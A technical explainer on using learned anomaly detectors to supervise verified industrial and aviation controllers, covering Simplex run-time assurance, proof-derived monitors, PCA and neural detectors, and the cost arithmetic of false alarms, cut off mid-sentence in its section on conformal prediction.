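# Learned anomaly detectors that supervise verified controllers, and how the arrangement fails

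## What does it mean for a learned detector to supervise a verified controller?

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank or the speed of a turbine, within limits. Some controllers are simple enough that engineers can prove mathematically that they keep to those limits. A learned anomaly detector learns from past data what normal operation looks like and scores new readings by how far they depart from it. The detector has no such proof, and it will sometimes be wrong.

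Some industrial plants, aircraft operators and power grids use a learned detector to watch a controller or machine that engineers have verified, certified or built by conventional methods. This reverses the usual arrangement in safety engineering, where a simple, trustworthy component watches a complicated one.

### A controller and its tank

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A water tank is a common small example. Staroletov, Schulte and colleagues describe one that is 65 cm tall in *Modeling and Verification using Different Notations for CPSs* (cyber-physical systems, or physical processes under computer control). A pump feeds the tank, water runs out through a small opening, and a sensor reads the level. The controller must keep the level between 10 cm and 50 cm by setting the pump's voltage.

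Most of the time the controller makes small corrections towards a target level. At 49 cm it instead switches the pump off until the level has dropped to 45 cm. The gap stops the pump from switching rapidly on and off. Near the bottom, a similar rule runs the pump at full power. Based on the published dimensions, a pump at full power raises the level by about half a centimetre a second near the top, so the last centimetre fills in roughly two seconds.

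### What a proof establishes

Staroletov and colleagues checked this controller in two ways. First they tested it in a 2,000-second simulation with a changing target level, and the plot showed that it met its requirements in that run. Then they used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software and physics, to prove that the level always stays below 50 cm.

The controller enters its pump-off state while the level is still below 50 cm. With the pump off, water only leaves, so the level falls throughout that state. In every other state the level is lower still, because otherwise the controller would have switched. Writing out this argument showed that it depends on the switching margin being greater than zero.

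This is formal verification: a proof that every possible behaviour of a model satisfies a written specification. The model here is a little generous, since its controller reacts the instant the level crosses a threshold, whereas real controllers read their sensors at intervals. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a simpler tank but put the interval in. Let x be the current level, m the maximum, and ε the longest time between two readings. The controller may choose any net inflow f, provided that

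f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Between two readings the level rises by at most f × ε, which is no more than m − x, the room left in the tank. So if the level is within the limit at one reading, it is within the limit at the next, and at every reading after that. For example, with room for one more litre and a reading every two seconds, the controller may let in at most half a litre a second. The proof covers every flow the rule permits over any number of cycles, which simulation can't do, however long it runs.

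The method has been applied to somewhat more than toy tanks. *Formal Methods for an Industrial Control System*, a summary of work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports a proof that equipment cooled by a model of a ship's chilled-water system would not overheat, given a set of assumptions, though the control logic was still simple.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements, and certification as determining whether it conforms to the criteria or standards for a class of similar systems. Testing and proof are both ways to verify a system, and certification may draw on either. In civil aviation, much of certification concerns how carefully people did the work. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes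 the five assurance levels used there, A to E, with A requiring the most rigorous development process. A flight computer can meet level A without any formal proof of its properties.

A verified controller has been proved to satisfy a written specification under stated assumptions. Few working systems fully meet this definition. Most of the plants, aircraft and grids that learned detectors watch are certified or conventionally engineered, and this difference matters when someone calls the underlying system "known to be safe". Even a full proof of a tank controller applies to the real tank only while the tank behaves like the model. The proof rests on operating assumptions, such as a working level sensor.

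### The usual order

Many useful controllers are too complicated to prove much about. The standard way for engineers to use them anyway is to have another component supervise them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting programs to explain the idea, which it calls "using simplicity to control complexity". In the example, an engineer has proved a slow sorting routine correct but can't prove a fast one. The system runs the fast routine but allows it only to rearrange the items, never to add, delete or alter them. It then checks that the result is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or the fast routine takes too long, the system uses the slow one, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

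Control is harder to check than sorting, because it may be impossible to tell from a single command to a pump whether the command is correct. The Simplex architecture is based on checking instead whether the system, after obeying the command, would still be in a state from which a simple controller could rescue it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional version as having three parts: an unverified advanced controller, a verified baseline controller, and a verified decision module that switches between them.

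A neural network could run the tank's pump, perhaps to save electricity. The network is then the advanced controller, and the ordinary controller with its pump-off rule is the baseline. The decision module reads the water level and decides which of them drives the pump. It has to switch to the baseline before the water reaches 50 cm, because physical systems have inertia and switching at 50 cm may be too late. If it reads the level once a second and the network might be running the pump at full speed, it has to switch at about 49.5 cm.

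Safety now depends only on the verified parts, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers. A level is *recoverable* if the baseline controller, taking over at that moment, would keep the tank within its limits from then on. The tank starts at a recoverable level. At each reading, the decision module lets the network's command through only if every level it could produce before the next reading is also recoverable. Otherwise the baseline takes over, and the level stays recoverable by definition. The tank is therefore always at a recoverable level, and so always within its limits.

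The argument needs some engineering to back it up. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, the simple component runs on time, and the simple component works correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a pendulum and a small rover this way, running the neural network in one isolated compartment of a chip and the safety monitor and backup controller in another.

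Mehmood and colleagues drop the requirement to verify the baseline. Their decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and replaces it only with another that passes the same check. They point out that a decision module could be safe simply by rejecting everything the advanced controller proposed, so they prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control throughout. An unnecessary switch in a Simplex system reduces performance but isn't dangerous, because what takes over is known to be safe.

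The principle has long been used outside formal methods. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should stay within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. Sha trusts those laws because they are simple, mature and well understood, though that isn't a proof. Nuclear plants also separate protection from control, and Canadian regulation requires the separation to be complete, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer, with a verified safe controller, for vehicles and robots built around large AI models.

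### What the aviation standard requires

Engineers now use *run-time assurance* as the general name for Simplex and its relatives. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea from a 1998 paper on Simplex to a first industry standard in 2017. The second edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind. It surrounds an untrusted "complex function" with four components:

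- An input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency before the other components use it.
- A safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the wider system, or both. It must detect behaviour indicating that the system will leave its safe state, and must then select and activate a suitable recovery function.
- A switch takes its instructions only from the safety monitor, and must pass on exactly one source of commands at all times.
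- A recovery function accepts only trusted data, has to be ready when the monitor selects it, and must keep the output within predefined bounds.

The standard uses two limits. The outer one is the predefined bound, and crossing it means the run-time assurance system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor acts. In the tank, these would be 50 cm and 49 cm. The designer must also work out where the protection applies, which is only where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard forbids operation anywhere else. It recommends, but does not require, choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, and it leaves the acceptable figure to each system's specification.

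All four components must be "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence shows they meet an acceptable level of rigour. This is broader than formal proof. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the components need the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. If a failure of that job would be critical enough for level A, the monitor must reach level A. The complex function can then have a lower level than the monitor, and Fenn and colleagues give level C as typical for conventional software.

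That condition is hard for a learned detector to meet. Fenn and colleagues found no widely accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learned components. They also note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so the same difficulty already occurs in the usual arrangement.

### Turning the order around

Suppose the ordinary tank controller now runs the pump alone, without the neural network. A learned detector trained on months of levels and pump voltages supervises the controller, even though the detector is the less trustworthy of the two. Every minute it scores the latest readings, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

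"Inverted arrangement" is a convenient description of a learned detector supervising a verified controller, not an established engineering term. Work on the subject appears under anomaly detection, fault detection or condition monitoring. Some monitors that supervise verified controllers are not learned. Mitsch and Platzer's method, for example, derives monitors from the proof to check whether the real system still fits the model.

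A Simplex decision module tests a written safety condition, while a learned detector tests whether the system's current behavior resembles its past behavior. The detector may therefore flag a tank that is being cleaned, even though it is in no danger, and miss a slow leak because it looks ordinary.

How much harm or good an alarm can do depends on what it is connected to. An advisory monitor can only inform a person, while a monitor with authority can change what the system does, for example by shutting it down. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 that involved both kinds. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning played "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but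 the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was supervising a human rather than a verified controller, which is the usual arrangement, but the case is a good argument for giving monitors authority.

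Suppose the detector can switch off the tank's pump, and it raises a false alarm when the level is at 30 cm. The tank can't overflow with the pump off, so the proof about the upper limit still holds. But water keeps running out, and on the published dimensions the level falls below the permitted minimum of 10 cm in about 40 seconds. The supervisor has caused a correctly working controller to violate one of its requirements. Engineers call such an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. If the alarm had instead handed the pump to another controller with its own proof, as in Simplex, the false alarm would have done no harm. An advisory monitor doesn't affect the proof, but the person who reads the alarm may still switch off the pump.

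Some designs fall between the two. Fenn and colleagues note that a monitor may either disconnect a component's output or only mark it as invalid for whatever uses it next. If that is a program that responds to the mark by changing what it does, the monitor has authority in practice. A learned monitor can also have authority without any inversion. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learned policy decided when a simulated aircraft should hand over to a recovery controller, and it consistently outperformed a policy that engineers had designed by hand. The learned policy supervised an unverified component, so this design is Simplex with a learned decision module.

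A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, and a missed alarm is a fault that the detector does not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, and precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault. These two measures are easy to confuse, but a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose the tank's detector scores one sample a minute, or 10,080 samples in a week, and raises 20 alarms, of which 2 are for real faults. Its false-positive rate is below 0.2%, but its precision is 10%, so an operator who investigates every alarm finds no fault in 18 of the 20 cases.

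In Simplex, the proof rules out the dangerous kind of missed alarm, and the baseline controller makes false alarms harmless. A learned detector above a verified controller has neither protection. It may still be worth having, because it might detect a failed sensor or some other broken assumption that the proof doesn't cover. The question is when adding the detector lowers the risk of the whole system and when it raises that risk.

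## What can a learned detector notice that a proof does not cover?

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof covers the real equipment only as far as the model fits it. A sensor, valve or pump can therefore fail while the controller follows its proved rule exactly. The best argument for adding a learned detector is that many such failures change the plant's data, including failures that no engineer thought to write down.

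### Faults outside the tank's proof

Suppose the tank's level sensor starts to read 4 cm low. The controller still issues the correct command for every reading it receives and switches the pump off at a reading of 49 cm, but the water is by then at 53 cm, 3 cm over the limit.

Or suppose that a valve is meant to close the supply pipe whenever the pump stops, but it has worn and no longer shuts. The proof assumes that no water enters the tank while the pump is off. With the worn valve, water keeps coming in, and the level can rise past the limit.

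The specification can also be wrong. If someone drills a cable hole through the tank wall at 45 cm, the controller will still keep the water below 50 cm, as proved, but water will run out through the hole and flood the floor. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a verified property gives practical assurance only when it connects to the requirements of the whole system. Finally, an intruder on the plant's network might falsify the data, for example by repeatedly sending a reading of 20 cm so that the controller keeps pumping.

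Larger plants have the same problems. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant with eight conventional controllers, none of them formally verified, and injects faults into it. One fault makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar low. The controller's normal target is 3.0 bar, so it closes down the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back up, which would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar. A separate protective system with its own measurements intervenes at 4.0 bar. Another fault degrades the vent valve over ten minutes until neither the controller nor the protective system can open it more than a fifth of the way. When nobody intervened, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant.

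### Principal component analysis

Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* that chemical plants record a great deal of normal operation and very few faults. Most detectors therefore learn from normal data alone. They are attractive in practice because they need no explicit model of the process.

The oldest widely used method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the tank's detector trains on months of paired level readings and pump voltages, where the level averages 30 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm and the voltage averages 6 V with a standard deviation of 0.5 V. The detector first puts both on a common scale by subtracting from each its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z₁ for the level and z₂ for the voltage.

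Water runs out faster when the tank is fuller, so holding a higher level takes more voltage. If the outflow grows with the square root of the level, as it does for a small opening, the training points lie close to the line where z₁ and z₂ are equal. If their correlation is 0.98, the variance is 1.98 along the line and 0.02 across it. PCA keeps the direction along the line as its description of normal behaviour.

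The detector computes two scores for each new sample. Hotelling's T² measures how far along the line the sample lies from the centre, relative to the usual spread. The squared prediction error, or SPE, measures how far the sample lies from the line. In general, if t is the vector of a sample's coordinates along the directions kept, Λ the diagonal matrix of the variances along them, and ẑ the closest point to z that those directions can describe, then

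T² = t Λ⁻¹ tᵀ and SPE = ‖z − ẑ‖².

For the two tank variables these reduce to

T² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2 × 1.98) and SPE = (z₁ − z₂)² / 2.

The table works them out for three situations.

| Situation | Level reading | Pump voltage | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 32 cm | 6.2 V | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Operator raises the target to 48 cm | 48 cm | 7.6 V | 11.7 | 0.08 |
| Sensor reads 4 cm low | 30 cm | 6.4 V | 0.16 | 0.32 |

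If the training data follow a bell curve, one normal sample in a thousand has a T² above 10.8, and one in a thousand has an SPE above 0.22. With these values as limits, the detector flags the biased sensor because the SPE exceeds its limit. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) sets out the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm if either score passes its limit, with the limits taken from a separate stretch of normal data. The choice of limits depends on how much trouble false alarms cause.

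Neither number in the last row looks odd by itself. The controller has brought the reading back to exactly 30 cm, and the pump often runs at 6.4 V. Only the combination is wrong, because the water is actually at 34 cm and drains faster than it would at 30 cm. Feedback control tends to hide faults in this way. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) notes that controllers can hold variables near their targets while the relations between inputs and outputs change substantially. A detector that reads only the measurements may miss the fault, so Vyas and Mercangöz give theirs the outputs of all eight controllers as well as 34 process measurements, for a total of 42 variables. They fitted the PCA model to 3,040 samples of simulated normal operation, and 23 directions accounted for 95.6% of the variance.

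### Neural networks and density models

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder h compresses a sample into a few numbers, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the sample from them. After training on normal data, the network rebuilds normal samples well and others badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score:

score = ‖x − g(h(x))‖².

For the biased sensor, the scaled sample is (0, 0.8). A network that has learned the relation between level and voltage would rebuild it as roughly (0.4, 0.4), giving a score of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This equals the SPE because an autoencoder without nonlinear steps can do no better than PCA. The nonlinear steps let the network fit curves. In the table, the SPE of 0.08 at 48 cm arises because the square-root relation bends away from PCA's straight line. An autoencoder that fitted the bend would score that sample close to zero, although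 it may not continue the curve correctly at levels that were rare in the training data.

A recurrent network reads samples in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Detectors use it to forecast the next sample, x̂, and score the difference from what actually arrives:

score = ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose the pump is at full power and the last reading was 46.0 cm. Under these conditions the level rises by about half a centimetre a second, so the network forecasts 46.5 cm for the next second. If the sensor has frozen and still reads 46.0 cm, the squared error is 0.25. A typical forecasting error of 0.05 cm gives a squared error of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller.

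A Gaussian mixture describes normal data as several bell-shaped clusters and scores a sample by how improbable it is. With weights πₖ, centres μₖ and covariances Σₖ,

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) and score = −ln p(x).

This suits equipment with several normal settings. Suppose a second tank spends 60% of its time near 20 cm and 40% near 40 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm around each, and the engineers leave the changeovers out of the training data. A reading of 20 cm scores about 1.4, and a reading of 30 cm scores about 51. T² on the same data would be only 0.04 at 30 cm, because it measures distance from the overall average, which is 28 cm.

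Every anomaly score misses some changes because of how it is calculated. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tests 11 detectors on altered data recorded from a sodium test loop and a simulated chemical plant. One detector, change-point detection, uses how fast readings change. When Blakely shifted sensors on the sodium loop by a constant amount, the differences between successive readings stayed the same, so the detector separated altered from normal samples no better than chance.

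The detector did slightly worse than chance on sensors pinned to a fixed value, because a healthy sensor always has some noise and a frozen one varies less than normal. PCA reconstruction separated the frozen sensors from the healthy ones perfectly. Blakely concludes that a few simple detectors are enough for a plant only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity.

### Unusual and dangerous

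None of these scores measures harm, and a sample can be very unlike the training data and still be safe. When the tank is at 48 cm, for example, T² exceeds its limit even though the operator chose a legal target and the proof covers it.

In a more realistic case, Vyas and Mercangöz warmed their plant's cooling water by 3 degrees, and the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%. The pressure that this valve controls moved by at most 0.011 bar and then returned to its target. The protective system acts only when that pressure is 0.35 bar above normal. A detector trained only on cooler water could well flag the new valve position, although the controller was working correctly. Vyas and Mercangöz applied the standard remedy of including disturbances like this in the training data, but it works only for disturbances that someone thinks to include.

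By contrast, a learned detector can miss replayed data. If an intruder records an ordinary hour of readings from the tank and later feeds them to the controller in place of live ones, the real level can reach any value without the readings showing it. The replayed readings are genuine, so a score based on resemblance to ordinary hours stays low. Blakely tested this by replaying old readings to detectors set to flag at most 0.1% of normal samples. The best detector in each of the four families tested caught essentially none of the replays, on either the real or the simulated plant. The replays were edits to recordings and put no equipment at risk, so they test only whether a detector would have noticed.

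A detector can also learn to treat a fault as normal. If the level sensor was already reading 4 cm low when the engineers collected the training data, the detector will have learned the biased relation between level and voltage. It might then raise an alarm when someone repairs the sensor.

Some learned monitors estimate how dangerous a situation is rather than how unusual it is. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a system will violate a written specification within a set number of steps, given the sensor readings so far. The specification might be a minimum distance between a landing aircraft and vehicles on the runway. The monitor learns from simulated runs how likely the system is to move from one state to another, and it keeps a range for each probability instead of a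 single figure. It then reports the highest risk that any combination of values within those ranges would give. Someone still has to write the specification and list the possible states and the moves between them, so the monitor can't help with a hazard that nobody has identified.

### Monitors derived from the proof

Engineers can check directly whether the real system still matches the model, using monitors that Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives from a proof. The monitors check whether the model allows each step the real system takes. They don't check the safety limit itself, because an alarm at the limit would come too late.

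For Mitsch and Platzer's tank, let x be the previous level, x⁺ the new one, f the net inflow that the controller chose, and t the time between the two readings, with m and ε as before. The tank can drain by at most one litre a second. The monitor accepts the step if

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

x⁺ = x + f × t,

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The first line checks the controller's choice, the second checks that the water behaved as the model predicts, and the third checks that the level was possible and the reading came on time. If the tank held 10 litres and the controller let in half a litre a second for two seconds, the next reading should be 11 litres.

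To find these conditions, a theorem prover tries to show that some run of the model leads from the previous reading to the new one. It can't finish the proof because it doesn't have the actual readings. The unproved remainder is plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly on live data, and it becomes the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts within its limits and every pair of successive readings passes the monitor, the tank is within its limits at every reading.

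In one simulation, the maximum water level was 1 and the level was read every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller asked for an unsafe inflow, and the check on its commands replaced this with a command to drain. At 12 seconds an extra inflow began, adding 0.05 a second that no command accounted for. The controller's commands were acceptable, so a monitor that checked only commands would have missed the extra inflow. The check on the whole model caught it at the next reading, when the water was 0.1 higher than predicted.

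The equation x⁺ = x + f × t is too strict for real equipment, where every sensor has some error. Mitsch and Platzer therefore let the model include known tolerances. If the sensor may be wrong by up to u, the actual inflow may be up to d times the commanded one, and the clock may run slow by a fraction c, the rule for the controller becomes

f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c) / (d × ε),

where xₛ is the measured level. Take the earlier case of one litre of room and a reading every two seconds, which allowed half a litre a second. With a sensor error of up to 0.2 litres, a pump that may deliver 10% too much and a perfect clock, the limit falls to about 0.36 litres a second. The proof now covers small faults, at the price of more cautious control.

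Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to systems in which the monitor can't measure the true state and has to infer it from other readings over time. They also prove when a fallback controller can still keep the system safe. If the monitor rejects a command before it reaches the pump, the fallback's command replaces it and the system stays safe. The monitor can detect a deviation in the water itself only after it has begun, but the corresponding guarantee requires the fallback to act from the start of the deviation. In practice, the system therefore needs a safety margin and a known bound on how far the real system can depart from the model between readings.

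*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proof to the executable program and tested the resulting controller and monitors on robotics hardware. The remaining runtime check is whether the machine's physical surroundings behave like the model.

Another approach checks a safety certificate during operation. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. B must also satisfy a condition on how fast it may fall, which keeps it from dropping below zero. For the tank's upper limit, B could be 50 minus the level in centimetres. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates for complicated systems, but checking a network at every state takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points along each dimension of a six-dimensional system has a trillion points to check,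 while a single path through the system may need only about a hundred.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore proposes a monitor that checks only the states the system could reach soon. At each observation, the monitor computes a region certain to contain the system's path over the next few moments and verifies the certificate there. Suppose the tank's monitor takes a reading every second and a fallback needs three seconds' warning. The method looks ahead by the warning time plus two observation intervals, or five seconds, during which the water can rise by at most about 2.5 cm near the top. If the monitor finishes each check within a second, a clear result guarantees that the certificate holds for the next three seconds. This guarantee requires that the region really does contain the path, so the monitor still needs a sound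 description of how the system can move.

### Which faults need a learned detector

Catching the worn valve doesn't require a learned detector. When the pump is off and the level still rises, x⁺ exceeds x + f × t, and a ModelPlex monitor rejects the step if the excess is larger than the tolerance. The alarm also means specifically that the proof no longer applies, while an anomaly score has no such definite meaning.

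A biased sensor is harder to detect. If the sensor reads low by a constant amount, both x and x⁺ are low by that amount and the equation still balances. The simple ModelPlex monitor could reject the step at which a sudden bias appears but not any later step, for the same reason that change-point detection misses a constant offset. A slow drift could stay within the tolerance at every step. PCA flagged the bias in the worked example because its data included the effect of the water level on the outflow, an effect that Mitsch and Platzer's tank model deliberately leaves out.

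An engineer could easily add that effect to the model of a tank, and the derived monitor would then have a chance of catching the bias too. The case for learning is strongest in systems like Vyas and Mercangöz's, where 42 variables form 861 pairs and nobody is likely to write down every relation among them that matters.

A monitor derived from a proof inherits any error in the specification, so it can't detect that error. A learned detector doesn't have the right specification either, but it could flag the water escaping through the cable hole if the tank had rarely been that full before or if the pump had to work harder than usual. If the hole was there during training, though, the detector would have learned the escaping water as part of normal operation.

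Falsified data can defeat both kinds of monitor. A simple controller that receives yesterday's readings with yesterday's target will issue yesterday's commands, so the replayed record matches both the model and the training data. Cruder falsification is easier to catch. Blakely also shifted the readings of related instruments together, preserving the physical relations between them, so a rule that checks only those relations would accept the altered data. The best of the classical detectors, the family that includes PCA, flagged nearly all the altered samples on both systems. Their training data included the unaltered version of the same hours, which may have helped.

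A leak is the clearest example of a fault that violates no written property. Mitsch and Platzer's tolerant model lets the tank drain at any rate, even through a leak, because losing water can't make it overflow. A monitor derived from that model ignores leaks, which is correct for preventing overflow. The PCA detector would flag a leak once holding the level at 30 cm took 6.4 V instead of 6 V. However, the biased sensor produced the same level reading and voltage, and so the same SPE of 0.32. Someone has to inspect the tank to find out whether it is leaking or has a biased sensor, which can let the water rise past its limit.

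## How many false alarms are worth one caught fault?

Inspecting the tank takes staff time, and shutting it down costs more. A lower alarm limit catches more faults but also causes more inspections and shutdowns when the tank is working properly. Signal detection theory shows where to set the limit when the costs of a missed fault and a false alarm are known.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose the detector has just scored a sample, and let q be the probability, given that score, that the tank has a fault. Let C_miss be the extra cost of staying silent during a fault, and C_false the extra cost of an alarm when nothing is wrong. On average, silence then costs q × C_miss and an alarm costs (1 − q) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

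q / (1 − q) > C_false / C_miss.

The score alone doesn't determine q, because q also depends on how common faults are. Let p be the probability of a fault before anyone looks at the score. By Bayes' theorem, the odds q/(1 − q) equal the earlier odds p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the score is with a fault than without one. The rule is therefore to raise an alarm when

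L > (1 − p) × C_false / (p × C_miss).

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same rule and applies it to airport baggage screening. The best threshold is higher because few bags contain a bomb, and lower because missing one could be disastrous. Landy adds that people seem ill-equipped to choose the best threshold when the target is very rare, which is a good reason to calculate it.

In the earlier tank example, a sensor reading 4 cm low moved the sample four standard deviations away from the line that described normal operation. Suppose that distances from the line follow a bell curve centred on 0 for normal samples and on 4 for samples with this fault. The likelihood ratio at a distance of c standard deviations is then exp(4c − 8). Writing β for the right-hand side of the rule, the best threshold is

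c = 2 + ln(β) / 4.

If one sample in 100,000 has the fault and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 100 and the threshold is 3.15 standard deviations. The detector then catches 80% of the faulty samples and flags 0.08% of the normal ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 4.88, and the detector flags one normal sample in about two million but catches just 19% of the faulty ones.

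The lower threshold is the cheapest setting for those costs, even though only about 1% of its alarms are real. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold is badly set.

The calculation requires knowing how the detector scores faulty samples, and a detector trained only on normal data doesn't provide that. Engineers often choose a tolerable false-positive rate instead and find out later how many faults the detector catches.

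### Rare faults

Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test wrongly flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds. Axelsson uses this example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to explain the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it.

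Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. A small installation might log a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, flagging just one innocent record in 100,000 would make about a third of its alarms false. Flagging one in 1,000 would make about 98% of them false.

The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 100,000 records, catching 70% of the intrusive records instead of all of them lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for intrusion-detection software is its ability to suppress false alarms. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Those results are old, but the arithmetic applies to any search for rare events.

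Blakely converts false-positive rates into false alarms per day for industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about 2.9 false alarms, and 1% gives about 29. Blakely calls three false alarms a day "a small enough load to argue about" and leaves the choice to each site.

Suppose the plant has one real fault a year and the detector catches it 90% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 1,050 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a year, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall below one in a million.

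This count treats every flagged sample as a separate alarm. If false positives come in runs, operators will have fewer interruptions than the count suggests. Some detectors also produce scores less often than once per sample. One of Blakely's detectors, a recurrent network, produced about one score per 20 samples, so at the same false-positive rate it would raise about one false alarm a week.

The better a system is, the smaller the share of its detector's alarms that are real. Verification and careful design lower the base rate of faults, so the detector raises fewer real alarms, but its false alarms continue at the same rate.

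### The break-even rule

Whether acting on the alarms pays depends on costs as well as precision. Suppose every alarm shuts the plant down, and let

- λ be the number of dangerous failures per hour,
- h the share of them that the detector catches in time,
- r the number of false alarms per hour,
- c₁ the cost of a dangerous failure, and
- c₂ the cost of a spurious trip.

Without the detector, failures cost λ × c₁ an hour on average. With it, the remaining failures cost λ × (1 − h) × c₁ and the spurious trips cost r × c₂. Shutting down for a real fault also costs something, but little compared with c₁, so the calculation leaves it out. The detector lowers the total when

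r × c₂ < λ × h × c₁.

Dividing both sides by λ × h × c₂ gives

r / (λ × h) < c₁ / c₂.

The left-hand side is the number of false alarms per failure caught. One caught failure is therefore worth up to c₁/c₂ false alarms. If a failure is as bad as 1,000 spurious trips, the detector may raise up to 1,000 false alarms for each failure it catches.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures in time and monitors a very reliable system, with one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years). At that cost ratio, the rule allows 0.0008 false alarms an hour, or one every 1,250 hours (52 days). The detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 0.12 an hour, 150 times the limit.

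If the same detector monitors a system that fails dangerously once in 100 hours, the rule allows eight false alarms an hour, well above the detector's rate. The table gives the losses for both systems over a year of continuous operation, with the loss from one spurious trip as the unit.

| | One failure in 1,000,000 hours | One failure in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of failures without the detector | 8.8 | 87,600 |
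| Cost of the failures it prevents | 7.0 | 70,080 |
| Cost of its false alarms | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| Total cost with the detector | 1,053 | 18,571 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but it multiplies the cost of the reliable system by about 120 and cuts the cost of the unreliable one by almost four fifths. It breaks even on a system that fails dangerously about once every nine months.

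The failure rate λ covers the whole plant, not just its controller, so it can be high even with a verified controller if the operating assumptions often fail. But λ includes only failures that nothing else would stop. In the simulated chemical plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, a separate protective system would handle some of the faults that a detector might catch.

With an advisory monitor, c₂ is the cost of an inspection instead of a shutdown. If an inspection costs a hundredth as much, the limit for the reliable system rises to 0.08 false alarms an hour, and the detector's rate exceeds it by only 50%. But h then also depends on the operator, and it will fall if the operator learns to ignore the detector after a long run of false alarms.

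For a monitor with authority, c₂ can be large because a spurious trip may itself be a failure, as when the tank drains too far. A fuller calculation would also include faults in parts the detector and controller share, such as the level sensor.

### Conformal prediction

Statistical methods can keep the false alarm rate of any detector below a chosen level. Conformal prediction does this by comparing the detector's score for each new observation with its scores for data that engineers know to be normal. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the method and provides software for it.

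The engineers first set aside n normal samples that they don't use for training, and the detector scores them. For each new sample, the software then computes

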